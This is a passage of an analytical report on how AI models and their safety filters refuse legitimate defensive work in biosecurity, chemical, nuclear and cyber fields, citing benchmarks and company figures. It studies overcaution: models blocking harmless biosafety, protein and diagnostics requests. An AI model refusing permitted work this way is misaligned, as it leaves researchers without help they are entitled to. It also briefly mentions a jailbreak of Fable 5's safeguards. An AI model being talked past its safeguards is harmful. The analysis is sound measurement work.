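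Grok 4.6 also answered tasks that aimed to neutralise a toxin and declined tasks that aimed to redesign one, which is the distinction an antitoxin researcher needs. Screening by reasoning is therefore a realistic option for providers, though perhaps not an easy one, since earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did significantly worse on the same benchmark. LatchBio did not publish exact rates, so the model might still refuse nearly half of the Routine work.

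### Detecting pathogens and interpreting data

Protective work made up only part of both main experiments. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) focuses on it. Its 100 pathogen surveillance tasks include identifying the organisms in a sample, tracing a sample to its likely source, and judging whether someone has engineered a genome. The researchers used the same 16 configurations.

| Company | Surveillance tasks refused |
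|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 to 31% |
| OpenAI, with the PI harness | 27 to 29% |
| OpenAI, with the Codex harness | 8 to 9% |
| Google | 7 to 15% |
| xAI | 0% |

These rates are surprisingly high for work that mostly requires little offensive knowledge. In the student competition, the models refused none of the questions about log analysis, the nearest cyber equivalent to this work. But the benchmark has no attack tasks, and the researchers don't say which kinds of surveillance task the models refused most.

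OpenAI's results also show that a refusal rate can depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model. The same models refused about three times as many of the same tasks with PI, a general-purpose harness, as with OpenAI's own Codex. The researchers don't explain the difference. A public-health laboratory may therefore learn very little from a rate measured with a harness it doesn't use.

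The blocked answers might not always have been useful. When the agents did attempt a surveillance task, they were right only 41 percent of the time on average, and the best configurations were right about half the time. A laboratory would have to check their work carefully even if no safeguard blocked any of it.

*BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tested newer models on 111 tasks that required an agent to interpret experimental data about viruses, bacteria and toxins. In one task, the agent had to decide whether a coronavirus variant escaped an antibody treatment strongly enough to rule the treatment out. OpenAI's configurations refused 31.4 percent of attempts, Anthropic's 24.6 percent, Google's 3.9 percent and xAI's 0.7 percent. Filters caused all of Anthropic's refusals and nearly all of OpenAI's and Google's.

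Some of these refusals may have been justified. Knowing how a variant escapes a treatment helps people choose a better one, but it could also help someone defeat a treatment. Fink's committee singled out experiments of this kind for review. Wang and colleagues accept that refusing such tasks is sometimes correct. For security reasons, they have not published refusal rates by topic, so outsiders can't check whether the blocks fell mainly on the most sensitive work.

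Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 9 to 17 percent of attempts in this test, depending on the harness, while the older Opus 4.8 refused 31 to 35 percent (calculated from the published counts).

LatchBio's *When It Answers, Fable 5.1 Is Strong* describes a trial of Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on all of LatchBio's biology tests. The model refused nearly all of the biosecurity and therapeutics tasks, and it answered only 7 of 100 tasks in one drug research test. Most of the biosecurity blocks came almost immediately, so the filter was probably reacting to the request rather than to anything the model had found.

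Outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The model refused some tasks on harmless-looking subjects, such as how a person's genes affect their response to a drug, but it never refused a task about zebrafish, mice or other standard laboratory animals.

Many of these refusals follow Anthropic's stated policy. Anthropic says it released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, although requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to Opus 5.

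LatchBio advises users of Fable 5.1 to turn on a fallback model so that a refusal doesn't end the task. If Opus 5 takes over, many researchers will still get an answer, because Opus 5 refused far fewer tasks in the test by Wang and colleagues. For those researchers, the harm from the block depends on how much less capable Opus 5 is at their task. An antitoxin developer might lose a great deal on a hard design problem but very little on a routine one.

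## Biology experiments that ask direct questions, and why results differ

Many people who ask an AI model about biology want a single question answered, not help with a whole research task. A nurse might ask how a rapid test works, or a laboratory's safety officer might ask what protective equipment the staff need. In a large experiment on direct questions, most models answered nearly every question that biologists thought they should. Some of the same models had refused a large share of harmless research tasks.

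### Sorting questions into tiers

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. The researchers work mainly at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts, which went through three rounds of review. The researchers sorted the prompts by who should get an answer.

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
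|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous topics | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Harmless biology | 144 | Everyone |

The first two tiers are the restricted prompts, which a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Of the 144 permitted prompts, 60 are boundary requests, which ask only for general or widely known information about subjects such as viruses, biosafety or the history of biological weapons. The other 84 cover ordinary biology, such as immunology and protein engineering.

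Each model received every prompt ten times, without tools or any earlier conversation. The researchers recorded a refusal if a filter blocked the request or if the answer left out the specific information requested, even if it offered generalities. A useful answer that included warnings did not count as a refusal. Three AI judges assessed the answers that no filter had blocked, and all three agreed about 96 percent of the time. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

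### Which permitted questions the models refused

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 percent of the permitted prompts. The clearest exceptions were Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent, and several other Claude models answered between 86 and 90 percent. These models also refused restricted prompts most often. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1, at the other extreme, refused 5.6 percent.

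Sonnet 4.6's overall refusal rate could hide a much higher rate for boundary requests. It refused 23.7 percent of 144 prompts, or about 34. If all of those had been among the 60 boundary requests, it would have refused about 57 percent of them. The true figure is below this upper bound, as shown by Marshall and colleagues' list of the subjects of the prompts that each of these two models refused in at least seven of the ten runs.

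| Permitted prompts | Refused by Sonnet 4.6 | Refused by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics and surveillance | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Symptoms, vaccines and treatments | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Epidemiology | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Biosafety and biosecurity | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Pathogen evolution | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All boundary requests | 23 of 60 (38%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Ordinary biology | 10 of 84 (12%) | 7 of 84 (8%) |

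Both models refused boundary requests at least three times as often as ordinary biology requests, but refusal rates varied widely among the protective subjects. Even these two strict models answered nearly every question about diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. However, each subject had only six prompts, so zero refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 46 percent. The prompts also concern general principles, such as how a diagnostic test works, so they are weak evidence about whether the models would help a laboratory design a test for a dangerous pathogen.

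The biosafety refusals are harder to justify. These prompts cover containment levels, basic risk assessment and types of protective equipment. Laboratory staff need this information to avoid infecting themselves, and it would help an attacker very little. The prompts also cover the rules on dual-use research, whose vocabulary may trigger a filter. The refusals on pathogen evolution matter to defenders too, because the subject includes the gradual viral changes that make old vaccines less effective.

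SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes over-refusal to models misjudging questions of borderline risk. That describes most of the refusals, but 10 of Sonnet 4.6's 33 and 7 of Opus 4.7's 28 were on ordinary biology. Protein engineering was one of the subjects most affected, which fits the high refusal rates Weidener and colleagues found when they asked Claude models to work on harmless human proteins.

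### Protective work in the restricted tiers

BioTIER counts some refusals of protective work as correct. The middle tier has 7 prompts about biosafety paperwork, which Marshall and colleagues restrict because convincing documents could help someone obtain controlled materials. Another 32 concern isolating live pathogens from sources such as environmental samples. A decontamination team may need to do this to check whether any microbes in a building are still alive, since a genetic test can also detect dead ones. Another 9 concern animal models of severe disease, which countermeasure developers use when they can't ethically expose people to a pathogen.

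Under BioTIER's standard, a verified researcher should get answers to all of these. The stricter top tier includes predicting which mutations would let a pathogen escape immunity, which Fink's committee would have sent for review and a vaccine developer might reasonably ask about. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing top-tier material from training data and making exceptions only for people who test the safeguards, so a vaccine developer would be refused even after verification.

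A high score on the permitted prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles the protective requests that require the most offensive knowledge, and refusing those requests raises its score on the restricted prompts. Refusing them may be the right policy for the general public, but a model can score very well on both parts of BioTIER while giving a countermeasure laboratory very little help.

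Defenders and attackers refused by one model could often get an answer from another. For 388 of the 398 restricted prompts, at least one of the 52 models answered in four or more of its ten runs. The best open-weight model refused only 47.1 percent of the prompts. If the answers were accurate, one company's refusals would prevent less harm than its score suggests.

### Why the biology experiments disagree

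The results differ most for GPT-5.5, which refused at most about 2 percent of BioTIER's permitted prompts but more than half of the harmless protein tasks in *RefusalBench*.

| Experiment | What the model had to do | What made a request legitimate | GPT-5.5's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | Answer a question | Experts agreed that everyone should get an answer | About 2% or less |
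| Weidener and colleagues | Help with protein research | The target was a harmless human protein | 57.9% |
| *BioSecBench-Refusal* | Complete a research task with software tools | The task came from published research | About 44% |

The results probably differ mainly because the experiments used different types of task. BioTIER's permitted prompts are mostly short and conceptual, while the other two experiments asked for practical work. SecureBio saw a similar split in April, when it tested an early version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. That version answered BioTIER's permitted prompts about as often as GPT-5.4 did, but it often refused most of the nine tasks in a protein-design exercise. Since the filter was off, these refusals must have come from the model itself.

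SecureBio's testers thought the model distinguished between conceptual and practical help. But in another of their tests, the same version refused none of the questions about practical virology, which cover problems that arise in laboratory experiments. Those questions test what a model knows, whereas the protein exercise required it to plan and carry out a design. The model may therefore be more likely to refuse when asked to produce something than when asked for practical detail. The protein exercise also had an openly dual-use aim, so it can't explain why GPT-5.5 refused so much work on harmless human proteins.

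Claude models are less sensitive to this distinction. Marshall and colleagues compared the models' patterns of refusal and found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. That helps explain why Claude refused many harmless requests in both kinds of experiment, while GPT-5.5 did so only when it was given a task to carry out. The pattern is moderate, with a correlation of 0.36 between how practical a prompt was and the measure that separated the companies.

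#### Other possible explanations

The route researchers use to reach a model can also change the result. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions of one model refused from almost none to all of the same hazardous tasks, depending on which safeguards were on. OpenAI strengthened the model's own refusals after SecureBio reported the gap. In the experiment by Weidener and colleagues, the companies' filters and the added instruction may also have affected the results. Someone would have to send GPT-5.5 both sets of prompts through the same route on the same day to find out how much of its gap comes from such details.

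The date explains little of that gap. Marshall and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 11 May and 2 July, and its score on permitted prompts hardly changed. Weidener and colleagues published their results between those tests, on 20 May. However, the 17 percent refusal rate that *RefusalBench* reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro on dual-use prompts is probably out of date, because Google appears to have added a stricter biology filter since then.

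The definition of a legitimate request also doesn't explain GPT-5.5's results, since a question about general biology and a task involving a harmless human protein are both legitimate by any reasonable standard. The definition matters more for *BioSecBench-Refusal*, because some of its Routine tasks involve dangerous organisms and would probably belong in BioTIER's middle tier. Refusing such a task would count as a false positive in *BioSecBench-Refusal* but a correct refusal in BioTIER.

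The rules for counting refusals are too similar to be a major cause of the differing results. Both BioTIER and the main results of *RefusalBench* count an answer that deflects the request as a refusal, and neither counts partial help as one.

Defenders can't judge a model by one published refusal rate. A public-health officer who asks GPT-5.5 how a type of vaccine works will almost always get an answer, but a researcher who asks it to help design a protein may be refused more often than not, even if the protein is harmless.

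### Whether stricter safeguards must refuse more harmless questions

Across the 52 models, those that refused more of the restricted prompts also tended to refuse more of the permitted ones. That could mean that every gain in safety makes a model somewhat less useful. Repeated tests of the same model are better evidence, because models from different companies differ in many other ways. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July, and SecureBio has since tracked others.

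| Model | Period in 2026 | Restricted prompts refused | Permitted prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May to 2 July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May to 2 July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 May to 2 July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May to 2 July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
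| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly, within 97% to 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% to 56.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 111 more of the 398 restricted prompts in July than in May, while its answers to the permitted prompts changed by the equivalent of about three prompts at most. This is strong evidence against a fixed trade-off. In May, the model itself wrote all of its refusals. By July, nearly all of them came from a filter, so Google probably added a filter or made an existing one stricter.

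GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 moved in the opposite direction. They answered many more restricted prompts than before but almost no more permitted ones, partly because they had already been answering nearly all of those. Loosening a safeguard therefore does not necessarily help people with harmless questions.

This evidence is limited because only one of the six models became substantially stricter, and the permitted prompts are easy enough that a new filter could block harmless design work without affecting the score. Gemini's changes were also spread broadly across the restricted topics, so some of its 111 extra refusals will have fallen on the middle tier, which covers dual-use research that verified researchers should be able to discuss. If the changes were spread evenly, about 42 of the refusals were in that tier.

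SecureBio describes the trade-off as "real but bounded", and the results for other models fit that description. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts and answered 99 percent of safe ones. In early October, Grok 4.7 refused 88.5 percent of restricted prompts and answered about 97 percent of permitted ones. No model in these published results has refused 95 percent or more of the restricted prompts without also refusing at least a tenth of the permitted ones, so the last few percentage points of safety may cause the most over-blocking.

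Even there, the over-blocking seems to result partly from poor targeting. The four models that refused restricted prompts most often, all Claude models, still answered at least half of the prompts on one of the most dangerous topics, which the researchers do not name. A filter that could block that topic but allow biosafety questions would improve both scores.

### Newer models on the public tracker

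SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly and posts the results on a public tracker. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the permitted prompts on 29 October, about half of Sonnet 4.6's score in the spring.

Opus 5.5 refused about 90 of the 144 permitted prompts on average, too many to be explained by boundary requests alone. Even if it refused all 60 of those, it must also have refused about 30 of the 84 ordinary biology prompts, or more than a third.

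When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it wrote that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". That statement was about the company's standard tests, which cover its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It doesn't contradict SecureBio's finding, but it would have badly misled a biologist who relied on it to predict how the model would behave.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example from diagnostics, a subject on which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had refused nothing in BioTIER. Two days after Opus 5.5's release, the blog's author described asking six models to research a technique used in clinical metagenomics, which identifies an infection by sequencing the genetic material in a patient's sample. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds and the other five answered. A molecular biologist graded the answers and gave the best two, both from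 open-weight models, 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for Claude Opus 5. This is a single question, but the refusal would have cost that researcher very little, because better answers were available elsewhere.

By 5 November, Opus 5.5 was answering 56.7 percent of permitted prompts and still refusing about 99 percent of restricted ones. SecureBio traced the improvement to fewer filter blocks, and Anthropic says it has been reducing its filters' false positives. The model with the strictest safeguard on the tracker became much more useful within a week with no measurable loss of safety, which supports the lesson from Gemini.

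In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent. Opus 5.5 came out the following month with similar safeguards and still refused most of BioTIER's permitted prompts. Boundary requests can still have a high refusal rate after a large fall in total blocks, if most of the blocks removed were on other kinds of request.

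After the November change, Opus 5.5 still refused about 62 of the 144 permitted prompts, nearly twice as many as Sonnet 4.6 had. BioTIER counts these blocked prompts as refusals even when a user's software would switch to an older Claude model.

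## Evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear protection

No published test appears to measure how often safeguards refuse questions from people who treat poisonings, clean up after chemical attacks or trace smuggled nuclear material. These fields have no equivalent of BioTIER or of the collection of real defenders' questions from the student cyber-defence competition. The nearest evidence comes from harmless questions about weapons, exams that test whether models answer correctly, and a nuclear classifier that Anthropic developed with the US government.

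### Harmless questions paired with harmful ones

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Scale AI, tested whether models could refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones on similar subjects. It used 500 harmful prompts about threats to national security and public safety, each paired with a harmless prompt by the same writer. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks how a famous 1950 robbery could succeed against modern security systems, and the harmless prompt asks only for an account of the robbery.

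The test has 180 pairs about CBRN weapons and explosives. Explosives are the largest group, and only 37 prompts concern chemical weapons. The researchers published separate over-refusal scores for this category for only five models, all open-weight. The table also gives each model's risk score, the average percentage of dangerous details on a checklist that appeared in its answers to the harmful prompts.

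| Model | Risk score, harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.2 | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.8 | 1.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61.8 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.4 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3 | 4.4% |

The most cautious of these models refused only 8 of the 180 harmless prompts. Four of the five refused a smaller share in this category than across the whole test, so the subject of weapons doesn't seem to have made them more likely to refuse a harmless question. An AI model identified the refusals and was right about 95 percent of the time, so the small differences between models may not be real.

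Closed models varied more. Across all subjects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21.8 percent of the harmless prompts, compared with an average of 4.3 percent for the 26 models tested. Knight and colleagues did not break down the closed models' refusals by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 109 harmless prompts, so its refusal rate for the weapons category could have been anywhere from zero to 61 percent.

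Anthropic's later models did better. Claude Opus 4 refused about 2.6 percent of the harmless prompts, and its risk score was still well below average.

All these scores are now out of date, and they were never a good guide to how safeguards treat questions about protective work. The harmless prompts mostly ask for historical or educational information, whereas a fire crew at a chemical leak needs practical instructions. The people who wrote the prompts were experienced at getting around AI safeguards, but the backgrounds listed in the paper don't include emergency response or radiation protection.

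### Newer models and a second language

The over-refusal table on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard stops at models from mid-2025. The leaderboard gives only risk scores for later models, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

A more recent version of the test, *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), does measure over-refusal. It has 1,235 pairs, up from the earlier version, and 389 of them concern CBRN weapons and explosives. The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in English and Korean.

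| Prompts | Closed models, English | Closed models, Korean | Open models, English | Open models, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 61.2% | 65.9% | 23.2% | 26.5% |
| Harmless, refused | 7.0% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 5.9% |

The closed models' refusal rates were higher in Korean, by 4.7 percentage points on harmful prompts and 4.3 points on harmless ones, so the extra caution affected honest users about as much as attackers. A Korean emergency planner might therefore have more trouble getting an answer than an American colleague with the same question.

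These figures combine weapons with fraud, political violence and leaks of sensitive information, and Lee and colleagues give no separate over-refusal rate for CBRN subjects. Their harmless prompts also have the same weakness as the original ones, because few resemble a professional's request for help.

### The nuclear classifier

Much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question about nuclear weapons is secret, so Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA spent a year testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the agency was allowed to share. The list was meant to separate conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

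Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts to test the classifier. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

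The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Anthropic concluded that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" and would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small test. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, the published figures reveal roughly what share of the prompts was harmful:

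(100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8) ≈ 0.73, or about 73 percent.

If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no mistakes on those 80, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 4.5 percent. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it calculated the final figures on new prompts or on ones it had already used to refine the classifier. Reusing prompts would make the results look better than they should.

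If one in 10,000 real conversations about nuclear topics were harmful, even a 1 percent false-positive rate would produce about 105 false alarms for every harmful conversation caught.

#### What happened with real conversations

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's live traffic. It caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The classifier had produced no false positives in the artificial test, but when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some live conversations that were only about the news.

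A second system corrected these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together, which gave it more context. This works for monitoring, where a company can take its time before deciding whether to act against a user, but it would be much less useful for a filter that has seconds to decide whether to block an answer. A company that used the same classifier to block requests would probably refuse some people asking about the news before the second system could correct the mistake.

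Anthropic has not published a false-positive rate for the live traffic, only this example and its judgement that the classifier "still performed well". The example concerns members of the public, and there is no similar information about nuclear defenders. An analyst tracing the origin of seized uranium has to ask how people produce and process such material. Those questions are much closer to weapons development than a student's questions about reactors, so a classifier that correctly allows the student's questions could still flag the analyst's.

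### Whether the answers would help

A refusal does less damage if the model would have given a poor answer anyway. There is some evidence on how well models answer questions about chemical emergencies. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested six models on the work of crews who respond to hazardous-material leaks and spills. American crews rely on a printed guidebook of about 400 pages, and the first few minutes often determine how well the response goes, so a model that could find the right advice quickly would be valuable.

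The researchers asked the models for advice on fire, health risks, public safety, protective clothing, spills and first aid, then compared the answers with the guidebook. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.7 percent. It answered 63.9 percent of multiple-choice safety questions correctly. On those questions, the models did worse on CBRN and chemical safety than on subjects such as workplace safety. Models often left out important numbers, such as how far to evacuate people, or greatly overestimated them.

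A crew refused by one of these models might have been better off with the guidebook anyway. But all six models are old, and current ones would probably do much better, so crews probably lose more from a refusal now.

The test can't show how often models refused. An answer earned full, half or no credit, so a refusal would have scored the same as dangerously wrong advice. Other tests of protective knowledge also focus on correct answers. *ToxPipe* used 474 questions from old toxicology board exams, along with open-ended questions about how chemicals affect the body. *Performance of Generative Pre-trained Transformer (GPT)-4 and Gemini Advanced* (Goto, Shiraishi and Okada, 2024) gave two models a Japanese exam for radiation protection supervisors. Anyone who repeated these tests on current models could record refusals separately with very little extra work.

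### What chemical weapons inspectors want from AI

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of 15 experts recommended several uses of AI for the organisation's own work. Safeguards would be much more likely to interfere with some of these uses than with others.

Much of the work is paperwork. Countries send the OPCW declarations about their chemical facilities and trade, some handwritten and some more than 2,000 pages long. The working group wants AI to turn these into searchable records and help find discrepancies, such as one country's declared exports not matching another's declared imports. This requires almost no offensive knowledge, but the documents name many controlled chemicals, which could trigger a keyword filter.

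For detection, the group mainly recommends specialised models that identify chemicals from instrument readings. These models aren't conversational, so the safeguards on general chatbots hardly affect them. But a chatbot could refuse if an inspector asked it to explain the result.

The group also suggests that the OPCW use AI to look for new ways of making known chemical weapons, especially from ingredients that the treaty doesn't control, so that it can find gaps in the controls before an attacker does. But an OPCW analyst would be asking for nearly the same information as an attacker, and a public AI service would have good reason to refuse. The warning signs of misuse proposed in the same report include unusual patterns of queries and work on toxic chemicals without a legitimate context. A provider that didn't know who was asking could see very similar signs in the analyst's requests.

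The OPCW may avoid part of this problem by running its own system. The working group recommends a chatbot for inspectors on a secure network with no outside connection, similar to one that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses for nuclear inspections. This is mainly to protect member countries' confidential information, but it would also avoid any filter that runs on an AI company's servers. The model could still refuse questions because of its training.

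The working group used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for several months to organise and draft its report, and didn't mention any refusals when describing this work. This is weak evidence about what inspectors would encounter, because drafting a policy report is much less sensitive than analysing a chemical agent.

### The tasks that nobody has measured

For spills, poisoning and radiation protection, researchers have at least tested what models know. For several other protective tasks, there appears to be no published measurement of either knowledge or refusals:

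- deciding how to decontaminate a building and whether it is safe to reopen
- working out who made a chemical agent, or where seized radioactive material came from
- checking a country's compliance with a chemical or nuclear treaty
- finding signs of a hidden weapons programme in public information

*Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary by osint4cbrne, argues that existing chemistry tests measure whether a model knows, reasons about or refuses dangerous chemistry, and that none measures whether it can help an analyst find a weapons programme in trade records, satellite images and other public sources. This description of existing tests is too sweeping, because *ChEmREF* tests protective advice. But *ChEmREF* doesn't test the detection work that the commentary describes. Such a test would be hard to build because there are few confirmed cases to use as correct answers.

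osint4cbrne also objects to using tests of biological risk as a stand-in for chemical risk, because the materials, supply chains and signs of production are different. The same caution applies to refusals. A company may use separate classifiers for different subjects, as Anthropic did when it built one from the NNSA's list, so Claude's high refusal rate for harmless biology doesn't tell us how it treats a question about radiation.

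Many dangerous chemicals are ordinary industrial goods, and truck drivers, warehouse managers and laboratory technicians all need to know how to handle them safely. A filter too sensitive to the names of chemicals could therefore affect far more honest users than one too sensitive to the names of rare pathogens. It would also add very little protection when the answer is already in a public guidebook. Defenders could use the guidebook instead, but they may not have time to search it during a leak.

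Results from cybersecurity are even harder to apply. A model that writes a working exploit may give an attacker most of what an attack requires, but building a nuclear weapon takes scarce material that no model can supply. Answers are also easier to check in cybersecurity, where researchers can safely run them on a test machine. Judging whether an answer about nuclear forensics is useful or dangerous would require experts, some of whom could not explain their judgement without revealing secrets.

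## Blocking in live use: company figures and defenders' accounts

In a controlled test, researchers choose the questions, so the results can't show how often safeguards interrupt defenders at work. AI companies have records of real use, and Anthropic has published several figures based on them. Most of these are averages across all users, and they are low. Defenders describe much more blocking, and some say a model refused almost anything to do with security. Both can be accurate, because defenders' requests are very different from those of most users.

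### What Anthropic's figures count

The figures use different units and denominators, so they don't form a single trend.

| Published | Figure | What it counts | Out of | Separate rate for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.38% | Extra refusals caused by the filter | Harmless queries | No |
| January 2026 | 0.05% | Refusals | Harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | No |
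| June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions in which a filter stepped in, rightly or wrongly | All Fable 5 sessions | No |
| August 2026 | About 85% lower | Biology requests sent to a weaker model | The number before an update | No |
| September 2026 | Roughly 60% lower | Cybersecurity interventions per session, for some users | The earlier rate | No |
| September 2026 | "Significantly" fewer | Blocks on defensive coding | Sessions graded as purely defensive | Yes |

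The first two figures are for filters aimed mainly at CBRN weapons. Anthropic trained the original version, Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. The rules permitted help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. In Anthropic's tests, the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent.

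Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.38 percent increase in refusals of harmless queries. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes the same number as the refusal rate on production traffic, meaning everything users sent. When Anthropic introduced the filter, it said the increase in refusals on its Free and Pro plans was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance.

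The next version refused 87 percent fewer harmless queries, mostly because of a change in design. A first check that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. Since the first check can't refuse anything by itself, its false alarms don't interrupt the user. The new filter also resisted attacks better. In 198,000 attempts, testers found only one high-risk vulnerability. Like the change to Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards, this is evidence that a company can strengthen a filter without blocking more harmless requests.

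If a model refused one harmless query in 2,000, the average user would hardly notice, but the earlier arithmetic showed that the refusal rate among defenders could still be very high.

### The launch of Fable 5

Better engineering had reduced mistakes, but Anthropic then greatly widened what its filters covered. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its earlier filters had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and that it was no longer certain this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced attackers, and its newest models were better at practical science. It therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry requests instead of Fable 5, along with requests flagged for cybersecurity or distillation.

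Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This isn't a false-positive rate, because it includes sessions in which the safeguards triggered correctly. It also counts a session with one flagged request the same as a session with 20.

The figure for Fable 5 is a share of sessions, while the 0.05 percent refusal rate for the other filter is a share of queries, so comparing them doesn't show that Fable 5's filters were 100 times as strict. If every session contained 20 requests, and each request independently had a 0.26 percent chance of triggering the filter, about 5 percent of sessions would be affected.

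In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". Biologists could therefore use the model for almost none of their work, even though more than 95 percent of sessions ran without interruption. Interruptions were rare overall mainly because few sessions involved the restricted subjects.

A small outside test by seconds0 found the same pattern. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, 15 from each of eight subjects, and Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With so few questions, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance.

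The overall rate of 36 percent depends on the mix of subjects, and more philosophy questions would have lowered it. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a user whose software switched to it would have lost very little on questions this easy.

#### Security work at the launch

Security specialists complained about the filter too. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, found that a request to write secure code triggered the filter.

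Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade publication CSO that in his first tests, the filter sent routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. In the later experiment by Kassianik and colleagues, Fable 5 refused only 5 of 93 attempts at an incident investigation from an old public exercise. Lee's tasks may have contained more material that resembled an attack.

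Other heavy users hardly noticed the filters. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI commentator thezvi reported being annoyed only that Fable would not answer questions about its own model card. thezvi argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable without such broad filters, leaving users with Opus for every request instead of just a few.

This is a good defence of the launch as a whole. A biologist who had been using Opus 4.8 was no worse off, because the same model still answered. But they gained little from the launch, while users in other fields got a much stronger model.

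#### A stricter filter after government intervention

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic conceded that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

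Anthropic had found that several less capable models, including its Opus 4.8 and another company's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It described what the researchers had unlocked as routine defensive work. By Anthropic's account, the new classifier therefore made Fable less useful to honest programmers to withhold help that was available elsewhere. The company may still have had good reason to accept this, since it was trying to restore access to the whole model.

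### What the later reductions measured

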